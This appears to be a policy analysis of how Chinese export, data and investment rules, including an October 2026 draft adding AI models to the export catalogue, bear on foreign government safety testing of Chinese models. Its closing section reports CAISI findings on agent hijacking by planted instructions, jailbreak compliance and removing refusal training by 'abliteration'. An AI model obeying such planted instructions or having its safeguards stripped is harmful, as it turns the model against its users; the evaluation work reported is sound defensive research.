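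The catch-all rule could apply to a model with its safeguards disabled. A developer would struggle to deny knowing of the risk if its own tests showed that the model could guide someone through making a nerve agent. A developer that had never run such tests could more plausibly claim not to know. But a company that is unsure whether an item is controlled can ask MOFCOM, which must answer "in a timely fashion".

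The licence conditions would be awkward for a US agency. The recipient must promise not to use the item for another purpose or pass it to anyone else without Chinese consent, which would be difficult for CAISI because staff from across the US government can join its tests. MOFCOM can also inspect the recipient's premises. MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide on a licence application, not counting time spent on inspections and expert advice, but there is no deadline if the export is important enough to need the State Council's approval.

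MOFCOM can extend the rules to foreigners who pass on certain Chinese dual-use items, or who use Chinese technology to make dual-use items abroad. *China's New Export Control Regulations* (Geopolitechs, 2024) points out that the ministry "may" do this but doesn't have to, so officials can choose their cases.

### Telling foreigners about export controls

Article 32 of the Export Control Law requires anyone in China who gives "export control-related information" to parties abroad to follow the relevant laws, and bars them from giving it if doing so may endanger national security or interests. The article doesn't define the term, which most naturally covers licences, end users and compliance records, and probably doesn't cover a model's score on a biology test.

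The article matters more if the tester asks which chips trained the model, since the answer could help Washington enforce its chip controls. A related rule requires a Chinese company to get MOFCOM's consent before accepting a foreign government's export control inspection, according to the law firm Covington. A company that accepts one without consent risks fines and suspension of its business. MOFCOM first announced this requirement in 2007, and the 2024 regulation gave it more legal weight. A visit purely to test a model shouldn't count as such an inspection, but it might if the visitors also examined the servers.

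The exit bans in Order No. 841 strengthened enforcement of both systems in 2026. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin from August 2026 advises companies to obtain any necessary dual-use licence before sending engineers abroad for training or technical support, and to keep records of what those engineers hand over. *841 号令深度解读*, by the lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026), explains that the order doesn't require everyone to seek approval before travelling.

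### The technology export catalogue

The second system rests on the Foreign Trade Law, whose latest revision took effect in March 2026, and on the State Council's 2001 regulations on technology import and export. The regulations define an export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, which includes licensing know-how and providing technical services. Technology may leave China freely unless a law or regulation restricts it.

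A company that wants to export a restricted technology must first get a letter of intent from MOFCOM, which reviews the application with the Ministry of Science and Technology. This review can take 30 working days. The company may begin substantive negotiations with the foreign side and sign a contract only after it has the letter. It then applies for the export licence, which can take another 15 working days.

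| | Dual-use system | Technology export catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an export | Moving an item abroad, or providing it to a foreigner anywhere | Moving technology abroad through trade, investment or cooperation |
| Unlisted technology | Needs a licence if the catch-all rule applies | Needs no licence |
| Known use in an AI deal before October 2026 | None | TikTok's recommendation algorithm |

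The catalogue suited AI better because it lets officials control a technology for commercial reasons, even if it has no military use. TikTok's algorithm chooses videos, so officials would have had difficulty presenting it as a weapon.

The two ministries revised the catalogue in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025. *China to Look Into Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says* (Liao, 2026) reports that the 2025 version has several entries closely related to AI companies. But according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell Onshore Roots Jurisdiction in the Meta Manus Transaction*, the controls on speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces cover only technology designed specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages. A general-purpose language model doesn't obviously fit that description. Chinese developers published the weights of many such models in these years, and the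 government isn't publicly known to have demanded export licences for them.

### TikTok: an entry added during the sale

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, operates mainly in China and is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. In August 2020 the Trump administration ordered it to sell TikTok's US business, citing national security. Microsoft and Oracle were among the bidders.

On 28 August, two weeks after the order, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology revised the catalogue for the first time in 12 years. The additions to its restricted list included personalised content recommendation based on data analysis, which is what TikTok's algorithm does, and interactive AI interfaces, such as speech recognition. The next day, the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, as saying that ByteDance should study the new list and consider whether to suspend the sale talks.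 ByteDance promised to comply, and in September it applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau for an export licence.

Under the new entry, the algorithm that made TikTok popular needed an export licence, and any buyer would want that algorithm. Beijing could therefore block a full sale by refusing the licence or by not answering before the American deadline, even though the entry didn't forbid a sale and the ministries didn't mention TikTok.

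ByteDance then negotiated a deal with Oracle and Walmart that would have let ByteDance keep the algorithm and Oracle inspect TikTok's US source code for security risks, but the parties never completed it. Oracle began reviewing TikTok's algorithm in 2022 under a separate plan to reassure Washington, and Beijing isn't publicly known to have objected. That review is a closer parallel to a model test than the sale is, because Oracle examined the technology without acquiring it. But Oracle was a company ByteDance had chosen to work with, not a government agency.

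Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the US market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. MOFCOM had already said in March 2023 that a sale would involve exporting technology and would need the Chinese government's approval.

The two governments settled the matter in trade talks. After a meeting in Madrid in September 2025, Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, described a basic consensus that included licensing the algorithm and other intellectual property to the US business. Chinese officials said they would review the technology exports under Chinese law.

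Chambers reports that a new joint venture took over in January 2026, with US investors holding a majority and ByteDance keeping 19.9%. The venture said it would retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's US cloud. Under the arrangement Wang described, ByteDance licensed the algorithm to the venture rather than selling it. Beijing is not known to have published an export licence or its conditions.

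The settlement suggests that Beijing can accept a copy of valuable Chinese AI technology running abroad, even with Americans retraining it, if the Chinese owner keeps its rights. The settlement became part of a much larger trade negotiation and took more than five years to reach, which is too long for a testing agency that needs a model before its release.

### Manus: a company that had already left

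Manus is an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Teams in Beijing and Wuhan developed it, and their company, Butterfly Effect, released it in March 2025. It relied mainly on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, so what the developers built themselves was largely the system around the model.

In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. It laid off most of its staff in China and relocated about 40 core engineers. On 29 December, it announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta reportedly required Manus to cut its remaining ties with China. The deal closed that month, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), although some Chinese lawyers later described it as only proposed.

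MOFCOM said on 8 January 2026 that it would examine whether the Manus purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology trade, overseas investment and data transfers. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had questioned two of the company's executives and advised them not to leave the country. MOFCOM said it wasn't aware of this.

Some later accounts describe the advice as an exit ban. CISTEC links the reported ban to Order No. 841, which it thinks now gives a clear legal basis for such bans whenever national security may be at risk. In export control cases, though, the order still requires that the person has broken a rule.

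On 27 April, the Chinese office that reviews the security risks of foreign investment issued a one-sentence decision prohibiting the foreign acquisition of "the Manus project" and ordering the parties to undo it. The office is housed in the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planner. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), the decision was the first publicly confirmed use of the security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

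Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* notes that many lawyers had expected Beijing to use export control. Investment review was probably easier, because under export control officials would have had to show that Manus had exported a technology listed in the catalogue. The investment rules cover "key technologies" and important internet services in general, and they include indirect investment. The office can also order the parties to restore the situation before the investment, and no one can appeal its decision.

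To use investment law, officials still had to treat an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one as foreign investment in China, and they didn't explain in the decision how it qualified. Chambers suggests, based on the word "project", that officials may have treated Manus as one continuous undertaking that began in China, whichever company owned it at the time. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, also thinks that officials looked past the move to Singapore, and adds that they probably feared losing technology, data and skilled staff to a major American competitor. Zhou's account is plausible but is an inference, since the office gave no reasons.

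Meta complied, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Manus told users in August that it would delete some data from the period of Meta's ownership, after giving them a chance to back it up. It became independent again on 1 September, with its three founders in charge. Tencent, ZhenFund, HongShan and other earlier investors had bought it back for $2 billion, according to market sources cited in Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) reported that Manus had secured $500 million in new financing by mid-October.

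### How Beijing uses its discretion

An entry for personalised recommendation could cover shopping apps, news feeds and music services as well as TikTok, but Beijing hasn't publicly tried to stop all of these from operating abroad. The broad wording lets officials wait until a particular transfer worries them, and if no entry fits, they can add one or use another law. The list may therefore change between the time a developer checks it and the start of a test.

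National leaders also take over the cases that matter most to them. ByteDance applied to a city commerce bureau, but the answer came through talks between the Chinese and American governments. In the Manus case, MOFCOM commented first, but a different body made the decision. An American request for an unreleased model from DeepSeek or Alibaba would probably get the same high-level attention, and the official who normally handles licences might have little influence.

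Moving abroad gives companies limited protection. Manus had a company, headquarters and team in Singapore, and Singapore's government said in July 2026 that the affair involved no breach of Singaporean law. Beijing could still act against Manus because its founders and important investors had strong ties to China. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account, argues that the decision doesn't ban AI companies from expanding overseas. But other companies can't tell from the published decision how strong their ties to China can be before Beijing intervenes.

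### Testing a model without buying it

The TikTok and Manus deals both involved a company losing control of a business. The investment review that stopped Meta's purchase of Manus shouldn't apply to an ordinary model test, because a tester doesn't gain control of the developer. The review's definition of control includes the ability to materially influence a company's technology, but running tests and reporting the results falls well short of that. China also has less commercial reason to intervene, since CAISI doesn't sell AI products and a test doesn't take the engineers away from China.

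Technology export law applies more easily to model sharing. Liao reports that Deng Zhishong, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Dacheng, wrote about Manus that giving a foreign party controlled technology from China without permission breaches these controls even if no company is sold. On that view, a free loan of weights to CAISI could be an export. If a developer had moved the weights to Singapore first, officials could ask whether that earlier transfer had needed a licence.

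The restrictions therefore depend on the form of access. API access leaves the weights in China, and before October 2026 neither the dual-use rules nor the catalogue clearly restricted it for an ordinary model. The model's answers could still contain controlled technical data, for example on producing a pathogen. Holding an inspection in China wouldn't avoid the dual-use rules, which cover giving technology to foreigners inside the country. It is less clear whether the catalogue covers inspections, because its definition requires a transfer out of China, but inspectors could take detailed technical knowledge home with them.

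Sending model weights abroad was the clearest example of technology transfer, but it needed a licence only if the technology was on a list or the catch-all rule applied. The October 2026 draft would change this by adding AI models to the catalogue.

A government tester has one option that Meta didn't have, because Article 7 of the dual-use regulation lets MOFCOM cooperate with other countries on export control, either under a treaty or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. China and the United States could use such an arrangement to agree on who may hold a model, for how long, and whether they may share the test results.

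A government can use test results to restrict the product tested, and China has punished a private tester for supporting such restrictions. On 5 August 2026, MOFCOM used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to bar everyone in China from dealing with Compliance Testing, an American company, because it had supported US communications regulators' measures against Chinese firms. The Shenzhen bulletin reprints the order. An AI evaluator working for CAISI could face similar treatment if the US government used the evaluator's findings to ban a Chinese model.

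## The October 2026 draft controls on exporting AI models

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding AI models to the technology export catalogue. If the proposal takes effect unchanged, a Chinese developer will need a licence to send the weights of its largest models to a foreign government, but not to let that government query the same models through an API.

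The proposal is in Announcement No. 48, which has two parts. The first is a draft list of technologies, which creates no duties yet. The second requires companies to register before they export anything on that list and has applied since the day of publication. MOFCOM (商务部, 2026) cites the Foreign Trade Law and the 2001 regulations on technology trade as its authority.

### From draft to final catalogue

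The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Xinhua reports that it would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. The previous revision, in July 2025, added techniques for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets those additions as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in the field. MOFCOM gives security reasons for the draft's AI controls, including the risk that people will misuse the technology or lose control of it.

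According to the ministry's press answers, officials consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies before publishing the draft. The public had until 15 November to comment on the choice of technologies, the numerical thresholds and the simplified procedures, so any of these could still change.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October. None is publicly known to have appeared by early December. The announcement sets no date for the final version, and the registration duty lasts until that version takes effect.

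### Which AI technologies are on the list

The main AI entries are these:

| Technology | Proposed status |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on core data and then offered as a service | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on important data and then offered as a service | Restricted |
| Large models that used at least 10^26 operations in training, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten | Restricted |
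| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| Other advanced agents, such as systems that can split a job into at least 20 steps or run at least 60 agents at once | Restricted |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced chip packaging | Restricted |
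| Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Restricted |

The two entries on training data apply to models of any size, depending on what they were trained on. Core data is tied to national security and the economy's lifelines, so a grid operator's model trained on detailed records of the power network could fall under the ban, while a chatbot trained on public web pages probably wouldn't. No official could license the export of a banned model, so a developer planning to show its model to foreigners has a strong reason to keep core data out of the training set.

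The words "and then offered as a service" make the ban's scope uncertain. Read literally, they exclude any model that the developer has never offered to anyone, including many of the unreleased models a foreign tester would want. But officials could treat the test itself as a service, and it would be odd to let a developer send such a model abroad just because nobody in China had used it yet.

The entry on important data could require a licence even for a fairly small model. The data export rules exempt companies from a security assessment for data that the authorities haven't identified as important, but it isn't clear whether the same exemption applies to exporting a model trained on such data.

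### The thresholds for the largest models

A model is restricted if it meets any one of the three conditions on computing, size and rank. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong 荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese current affairs magazine, describes this entry as covering a large model's core technology. That would naturally include the weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training) and code.

The computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The size threshold will probably catch more models, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters to produce each word. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Suppose a model has 2.4 trillion parameters, uses 60 billion of them at a time and trains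 on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (6 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

This is about a seventh of the computing threshold, but the model would still be restricted because it has more than 2 trillion parameters.

The ranking condition is the hardest to plan around. Token Runner reports that a note in the draft's annex defines it as ranking in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Rankings differ between evaluations, and a model can enter or leave the top ten within weeks. A developer might start arranging a test when its model ranks twelfth and find that it needs a licence by the time the weights are ready to send. An unreleased model may have no public ranking, though officials could still look at the developer's own scores on public tests.

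MOFCOM doesn't name any models. Rong lists three with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, which made it the world's largest open model when it was released in July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong says it ranks in the top ten.

The draft excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong therefore expects no real restriction on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so its weights would need a licence.

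The exclusion covers only what the developer has published. An unreleased successor to DeepSeek-V4-Pro would not qualify, nor would an unpublished version of V4-Pro with its refusal training removed. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) predicts that the draft will give Chinese companies expanding overseas more clearly defined restrictions. The parameter count is a clear criterion that a developer can check quickly, but the ranking is much less clear.

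### Could the draft catch cyber evaluation tools?

Cyber tests are among CAISI's priorities, and two of the draft entries concern the abilities those tests measure. One would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI (mutating code means rewriting it so that security software no longer recognises it). The other would restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI's help.

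The ban on malicious-code technology probably covers systems built or trained to write malicious code, rather than general-purpose models. Most leading models can write some malicious code once their safeguards are removed, and a ban on exporting all of them would be inconsistent with the draft's easy terms for open-source releases.

Some evaluation tools fit that description quite well. A cyber test usually consists of tasks, worked solutions, and a "harness", the software that lets a model run commands and try again when it fails. The tasks alone, such as a description of a practice network to break into, probably aren't covered. A harness that directs a model to search real software for flaws does the same job as a vulnerability discovery tool, so exporting it might well require a licence. Exporting a harness that makes a model rewrite malware until it escapes detection could be prohibited.

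Neither the announcement nor the press answers contain an exception for defensive research or safety testing. MOFCOM says it worries that people could use malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, or to get round national defences. It also warns of the technology reaching non-state actors or "malicious entities". A government testing agency is not a non-state actor, but Chinese officials may worry just as much about the technology reaching a foreign state that has its own cyber forces.

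Foreign testers could avoid most of this problem by using their own tools. The catalogue controls what leaves China, so a developer that only provides access to a model exports no evaluation software. The draft also excludes public tools. CAISI would still want to see the developer's own harness if it doubted the developer's scores, since a weak harness can make a capable model look harmless.

The draft would do little to stop foreign cyber tests of models that are already public. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that anyone could download the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 when the proposal came out.

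The draft could also restrict the export of biological tests. It would prohibit exporting certain technology for working with disease-causing microbes, which the ministry says bears directly on human health and China's biosecurity. A textbook question about a virus should not fall under this prohibition, but an answer key containing an unpublished laboratory method might, even if the developer had already cleared it under the data rules.

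### What counts as exporting a model

MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. In its press answers, the ministry applied this test to the common ways of offering a model abroad.

The draft controls on large models cover deploying a restricted model on computers abroad. They exclude API calls, apps, websites, software that customers rent online, and lightweight versions that run locally on a user's device. Chinese companies can therefore keep selling API access to foreign customers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as part of an effort to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington.

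However, the exclusion doesn't cover *prohibited* models, because the ministry's answer refers to companies that use *restricted* large models to provide these services. A developer that gave a foreign government API access to a model trained on core data couldn't rely on the answer. It could argue that the technology had stayed in China, but it would be taking a serious risk.

It is also uncertain how much access a special API could give without counting as an export. An evaluator might ask to see the model's internal activity or to retrain the model on the developer's servers. Both would leave the weights in China, so a developer could argue that no technology had been transferred. But detailed records of internal activity show much more about how a model works than its answers do, and officials might treat sending those records abroad as an export itself. The ministry's reference to "API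 calls" most naturally means ordinary queries.

The answer about APIs concerns large models, while advanced agents have their own entry. The same reasoning should apply to agents, since letting a foreign tester use one over the internet also keeps the technology in China, but MOFCOM hasn't said so. If the developer gave the tester the agent's software to run abroad, it would be exporting that software.

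### Automatic licensing

Exporting a restricted technology normally requires a letter of intent from MOFCOM and then a licence, which together can take 45 working days. The draft would offer automatic licensing in several situations. MOFCOM says exports should then go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them.

For AI, these situations include:

- releasing technology as open source;
- using a computing centre abroad that a Chinese company has built and runs itself;
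- having chips manufactured abroad;
- joint research and development that uses foreign resources;
- taking part in international standard-setting.

The ministry separately said that a model deployed on a company's own cloud abroad could qualify, as could other deployments where the risk is relatively easy to control.

New open-source releases would therefore be lightly controlled. A developer would need an automatic licence to publish the weights of a restricted model for the first time, and those weights would then be in the public domain. This would give MOFCOM a record of each large release and a chance to object beforehand. The ministry says exports would "basically" proceed on application, so it hasn't ruled out refusing some.

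A safety test doesn't clearly fit any of these situations. A Chinese laboratory and a foreign institute that developed new testing methods together could call their work joint research and development. That argument would be weaker if the foreign side only tested a finished model, because the Chinese side would be supplying technology without developing any. The standards category could help a developer share evaluation methods with an international committee, but it would be hard to justify sending a model with 2 trillion parameters to a government on that basis.

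The ministry's list is open-ended, so officials could add government safety tests without redesigning the system. They could find some support for this in the same press answers, where MOFCOM said that China wants to work with other countries, on the basis of mutual respect and equality, against the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it.

Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025, may get better terms. MOFCOM promised "more convenience and support" for the technology exports that members need for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. It made no such promise to other governments, and it didn't say whether the support means automatic licences, faster decisions or something else. Testing isn't one of the listed purposes, although a member government could argue that it needs to examine models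 to write rules for them.

### Registration: the part already in force

Companies must register an export of a listed technology in four situations:

1. They transfer ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property.
2. They license technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner of technology in China, or whoever actually controls it, becomes a foreign party.
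4. MOFCOM expressly requires registration, by notice or in some other form.

The third situation would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce Uncertainty* (2026), points out that the duty applies to more than traditional technology transfers and could affect investments and corporate deals.

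The company registers on MOFCOM's online platform. It must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the export. It can use one form for several technologies sent to one recipient at the same time. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but weren't complete on 16 October, so a company that had already agreed to supply a foreign partner with successive versions of a model should have registered the remaining versions.

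Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, though they can ask the two ministries for help. The announcement sets no waiting period or penalty. A company that ignored the duty might still be breaking technology trade rules, which could expose its staff to the exit bans in Order No. 841.

On 23 October MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The registration took a week at most. The filing suggests that companies treat an open release as licensing technology for use abroad, presumably because an open licence lets people in any country use the model.

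For now, registration is the only duty that Announcement No. 48 imposes, even for technologies on the draft's prohibited list. In principle, a developer could register the export of a model trained on core data and then send the model abroad without breaching the catalogue. But MOFCOM would learn of the export from the registration form, and the data rules would still apply. The ministry could also invoke the temporary controls or the catch-all rule in the Export Control Law.

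Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, also quoted by China Money Network, stresses that export control usually doesn't mean an export ban. But even if MOFCOM never refuses anyone, registration lets it learn which foreigners want which technologies before it settles the final list.

### One model, three routes

Suppose a private Chinese developer has an unreleased model with 2.4 trillion parameters and offers it, with its normal safeguards, to a foreign government for testing. The developer trained it on ordinary data, so only its size brings it under the draft controls. The table lists the second route, a server abroad, twice because the result depends on who runs the server.

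| Route | Duty now | If the draft takes effect unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| API, with the model on servers in China | Probably none | No licence |
| The developer's own server abroad | Registration if the developer licenses the model to a foreign subsidiary or to the tester | Licence needed; automatic licensing may be available |
| A server abroad run by the foreign government | Registration | Ordinary licence |
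| Open release | Registration, as MiniMax did | Automatic licence, then no control on the published version |

The API is the easiest route. MOFCOM's answer about APIs concerned the final catalogue, so it doesn't strictly settle the present registration duty. But the developer would be letting the government use a service, and the technology would stay in China. The test could begin as soon as the developer had dealt with the data rules.

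If the developer put the model on its own server in Singapore, whether it currently had to register would depend on the contracts. The announcement requires registration when a company licenses technology for use abroad, and a developer that kept both the model and the server might not be licensing the model to anyone. But most developers use a local subsidiary, which would need permission to run the model. Under the draft, this deployment would be an export regardless of the contracts. The developer could ask for an automatic licence, but would have to persuade officials that the risk was under control even with a foreign government as the user.

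A government that wanted the weights on its own machines would face the slowest procedure. The developer couldn't begin substantive negotiations until it had MOFCOM's letter of intent, which officials could refuse to issue. For a test before release, the developer would have to apply for that letter at least nine weeks ahead, probably before it had finished training the model.

The draft would make it easier and much quicker for a developer to release a powerful model openly than to share it privately with a foreign government's safety agency. The developer could get an automatic licence and publish the weights, and the government could download them like anyone else. It would then have the same copy it would have received privately, but too late to warn anyone before release.

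Requiring a longer procedure for private transfers than for open publication has a commercial logic. Chinese companies compete for foreign users partly by publishing their models, and MOFCOM says it wants to support open-source development. A private transfer gives one foreign recipient an advantage over everyone else, including Chinese competitors. But the rule works badly as a way to manage dangerous capabilities. A developer unsure whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have the most reason to arrange an outside test before publishing, and would face the longer procedure to arrange that test.

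### Governments and models without safeguards

Neither the announcement nor the press answers mention testing by foreign governments or distinguish between governments and commercial customers. As worded, the API exclusion therefore applies to CAISI as it would to a foreign company. MOFCOM also described the controls as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

The recipient's identity could still decide the outcome where officials have discretion. MOFCOM would view an application for an ordinary licence to send weights to the US Commerce Department very differently from one to send them to a foreign hospital. Applicants give the recipient and intended use on the registration form, so the ministry would see the difference straight away.

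The draft doesn't mention safeguards-off access either. The API exclusion doesn't require a model to have refusal training or filters, so a developer could argue that a version without them doesn't need an export license as long as it stays on servers in China. This argument is good for general conversation but weaker for cyber tests. If the developer had also trained the model to write malware, to measure its maximum capability, the model would start to resemble the technology that the draft would ban. The catch-all rule for dual-use items could also apply.

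The fourth ground for registration lets MOFCOM require registration by notice, so the ministry could act quickly if it were worried about a foreign government testing a model with its safeguards off. The announcement does not limit this power to cases where weights leave the country. A developer planning to give a foreign government this kind of access would be wise to ask the ministry first, in writing, and to describe the version it would offer and the tests it expects the foreign government to run.

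## US government tests of DeepSeek without Chinese permission

A foreign government needs no Chinese approval to test a model whose weights are already public. In September 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation of this kind, covering three DeepSeek models. It has since assessed five more Chinese models, one jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). As of early December 2026, the most recent on NIST's list is Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

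### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says CAISI used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some were public, and others were private ones CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from local copies of their weights, according to Ticong (2025) in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

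The best American model beat DeepSeek's strongest, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions that turn an AI agent against its user. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

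CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. China's filing tests require politically acceptable answers, so an answer that helps a model pass them can count against it in CAISI's tests.

### Five later assessments

| Model and developer | Published | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | 12 December 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release; solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
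| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier; 44% on a private software benchmark, against 78% for GPT-5.5 |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | 17 July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier; 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | 23 July 2026 | 32% on ExploitBench; completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts |
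| GLM-5.3, Z.ai | 17 September 2026 | Most cyber-capable open-weight model; about 9.8 points out of 16 (61%) on ExploitBench |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to write code that exploits each flaw, and the score depends on what the code can do when it runs.

To estimate how far one model trails another, CAISI borrows a method from exam marking. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

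P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some weren't public, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained on those. Being able to check a developer's claims is probably the most useful thing a government gets from testing without permission.

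Government tests sometimes support the developers' claims. Z.ai reported a score of about 8.70 for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a little below CAISI's figure. Japan's AI Safety Institute got 8.34, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one.

The Japanese test nearly went wrong, however. On the first run GLM-5.3 scored 0.61, well below its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and on 32 of the 41 tasks it never submitted any code for marking. The institute changed three settings that governed how the model's reasoning was recorded and passed back to it, and GLM-5.3 then reached the highest level of attack on eight tasks, compared with none for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's engineers might have spotted the fault at once. Without the developer's help, a tester has to find such errors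 itself, which CAISI does partly by reproducing a few of the developer's published scores.

UK AISI has also published an analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. It found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI's cyber tests had also found the two models comparable.

### Why Chinese law did not stand in the way

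According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the center downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek weights from Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to either company's API or to any other firm hosting the models.

The developers had already published the weights, so nobody in China had to give CAISI anything, and Article 36 of the Data Security Law was hardly relevant. At the time of publication, the technology export catalogue didn't clearly cover general-purpose models. The secrecy rules exclude information that is already lawfully public, and the October 2026 draft wouldn't require a licence for downloading published weights.

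The Kimi K3 test shows a second route. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates, so they presumably tested a hosted version. They don't say who hosted it or whether Moonshot helped. If they used the ordinary service, which was open to foreign customers, the weights were not transferred and export control had little to restrict.

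This route limited the testing. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests and had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. That estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models. Using a developer's API also means sending the developer the test questions, which matters for a private benchmark that CAISI wants to reuse.

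### Testing without safeguards

CAISI relies on developers for access to versions of closed American models with the safeguards turned off. For Chinese models with published weights, it can make such a version itself, for example by "abliteration", which alters the weights to suppress refusals.

CAISI, however, left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. This may have made little difference to the cyber tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for working attack code without stating a malicious purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often than American models did but still refused some, so CAISI could have learned more from a copy with the refusal training removed.

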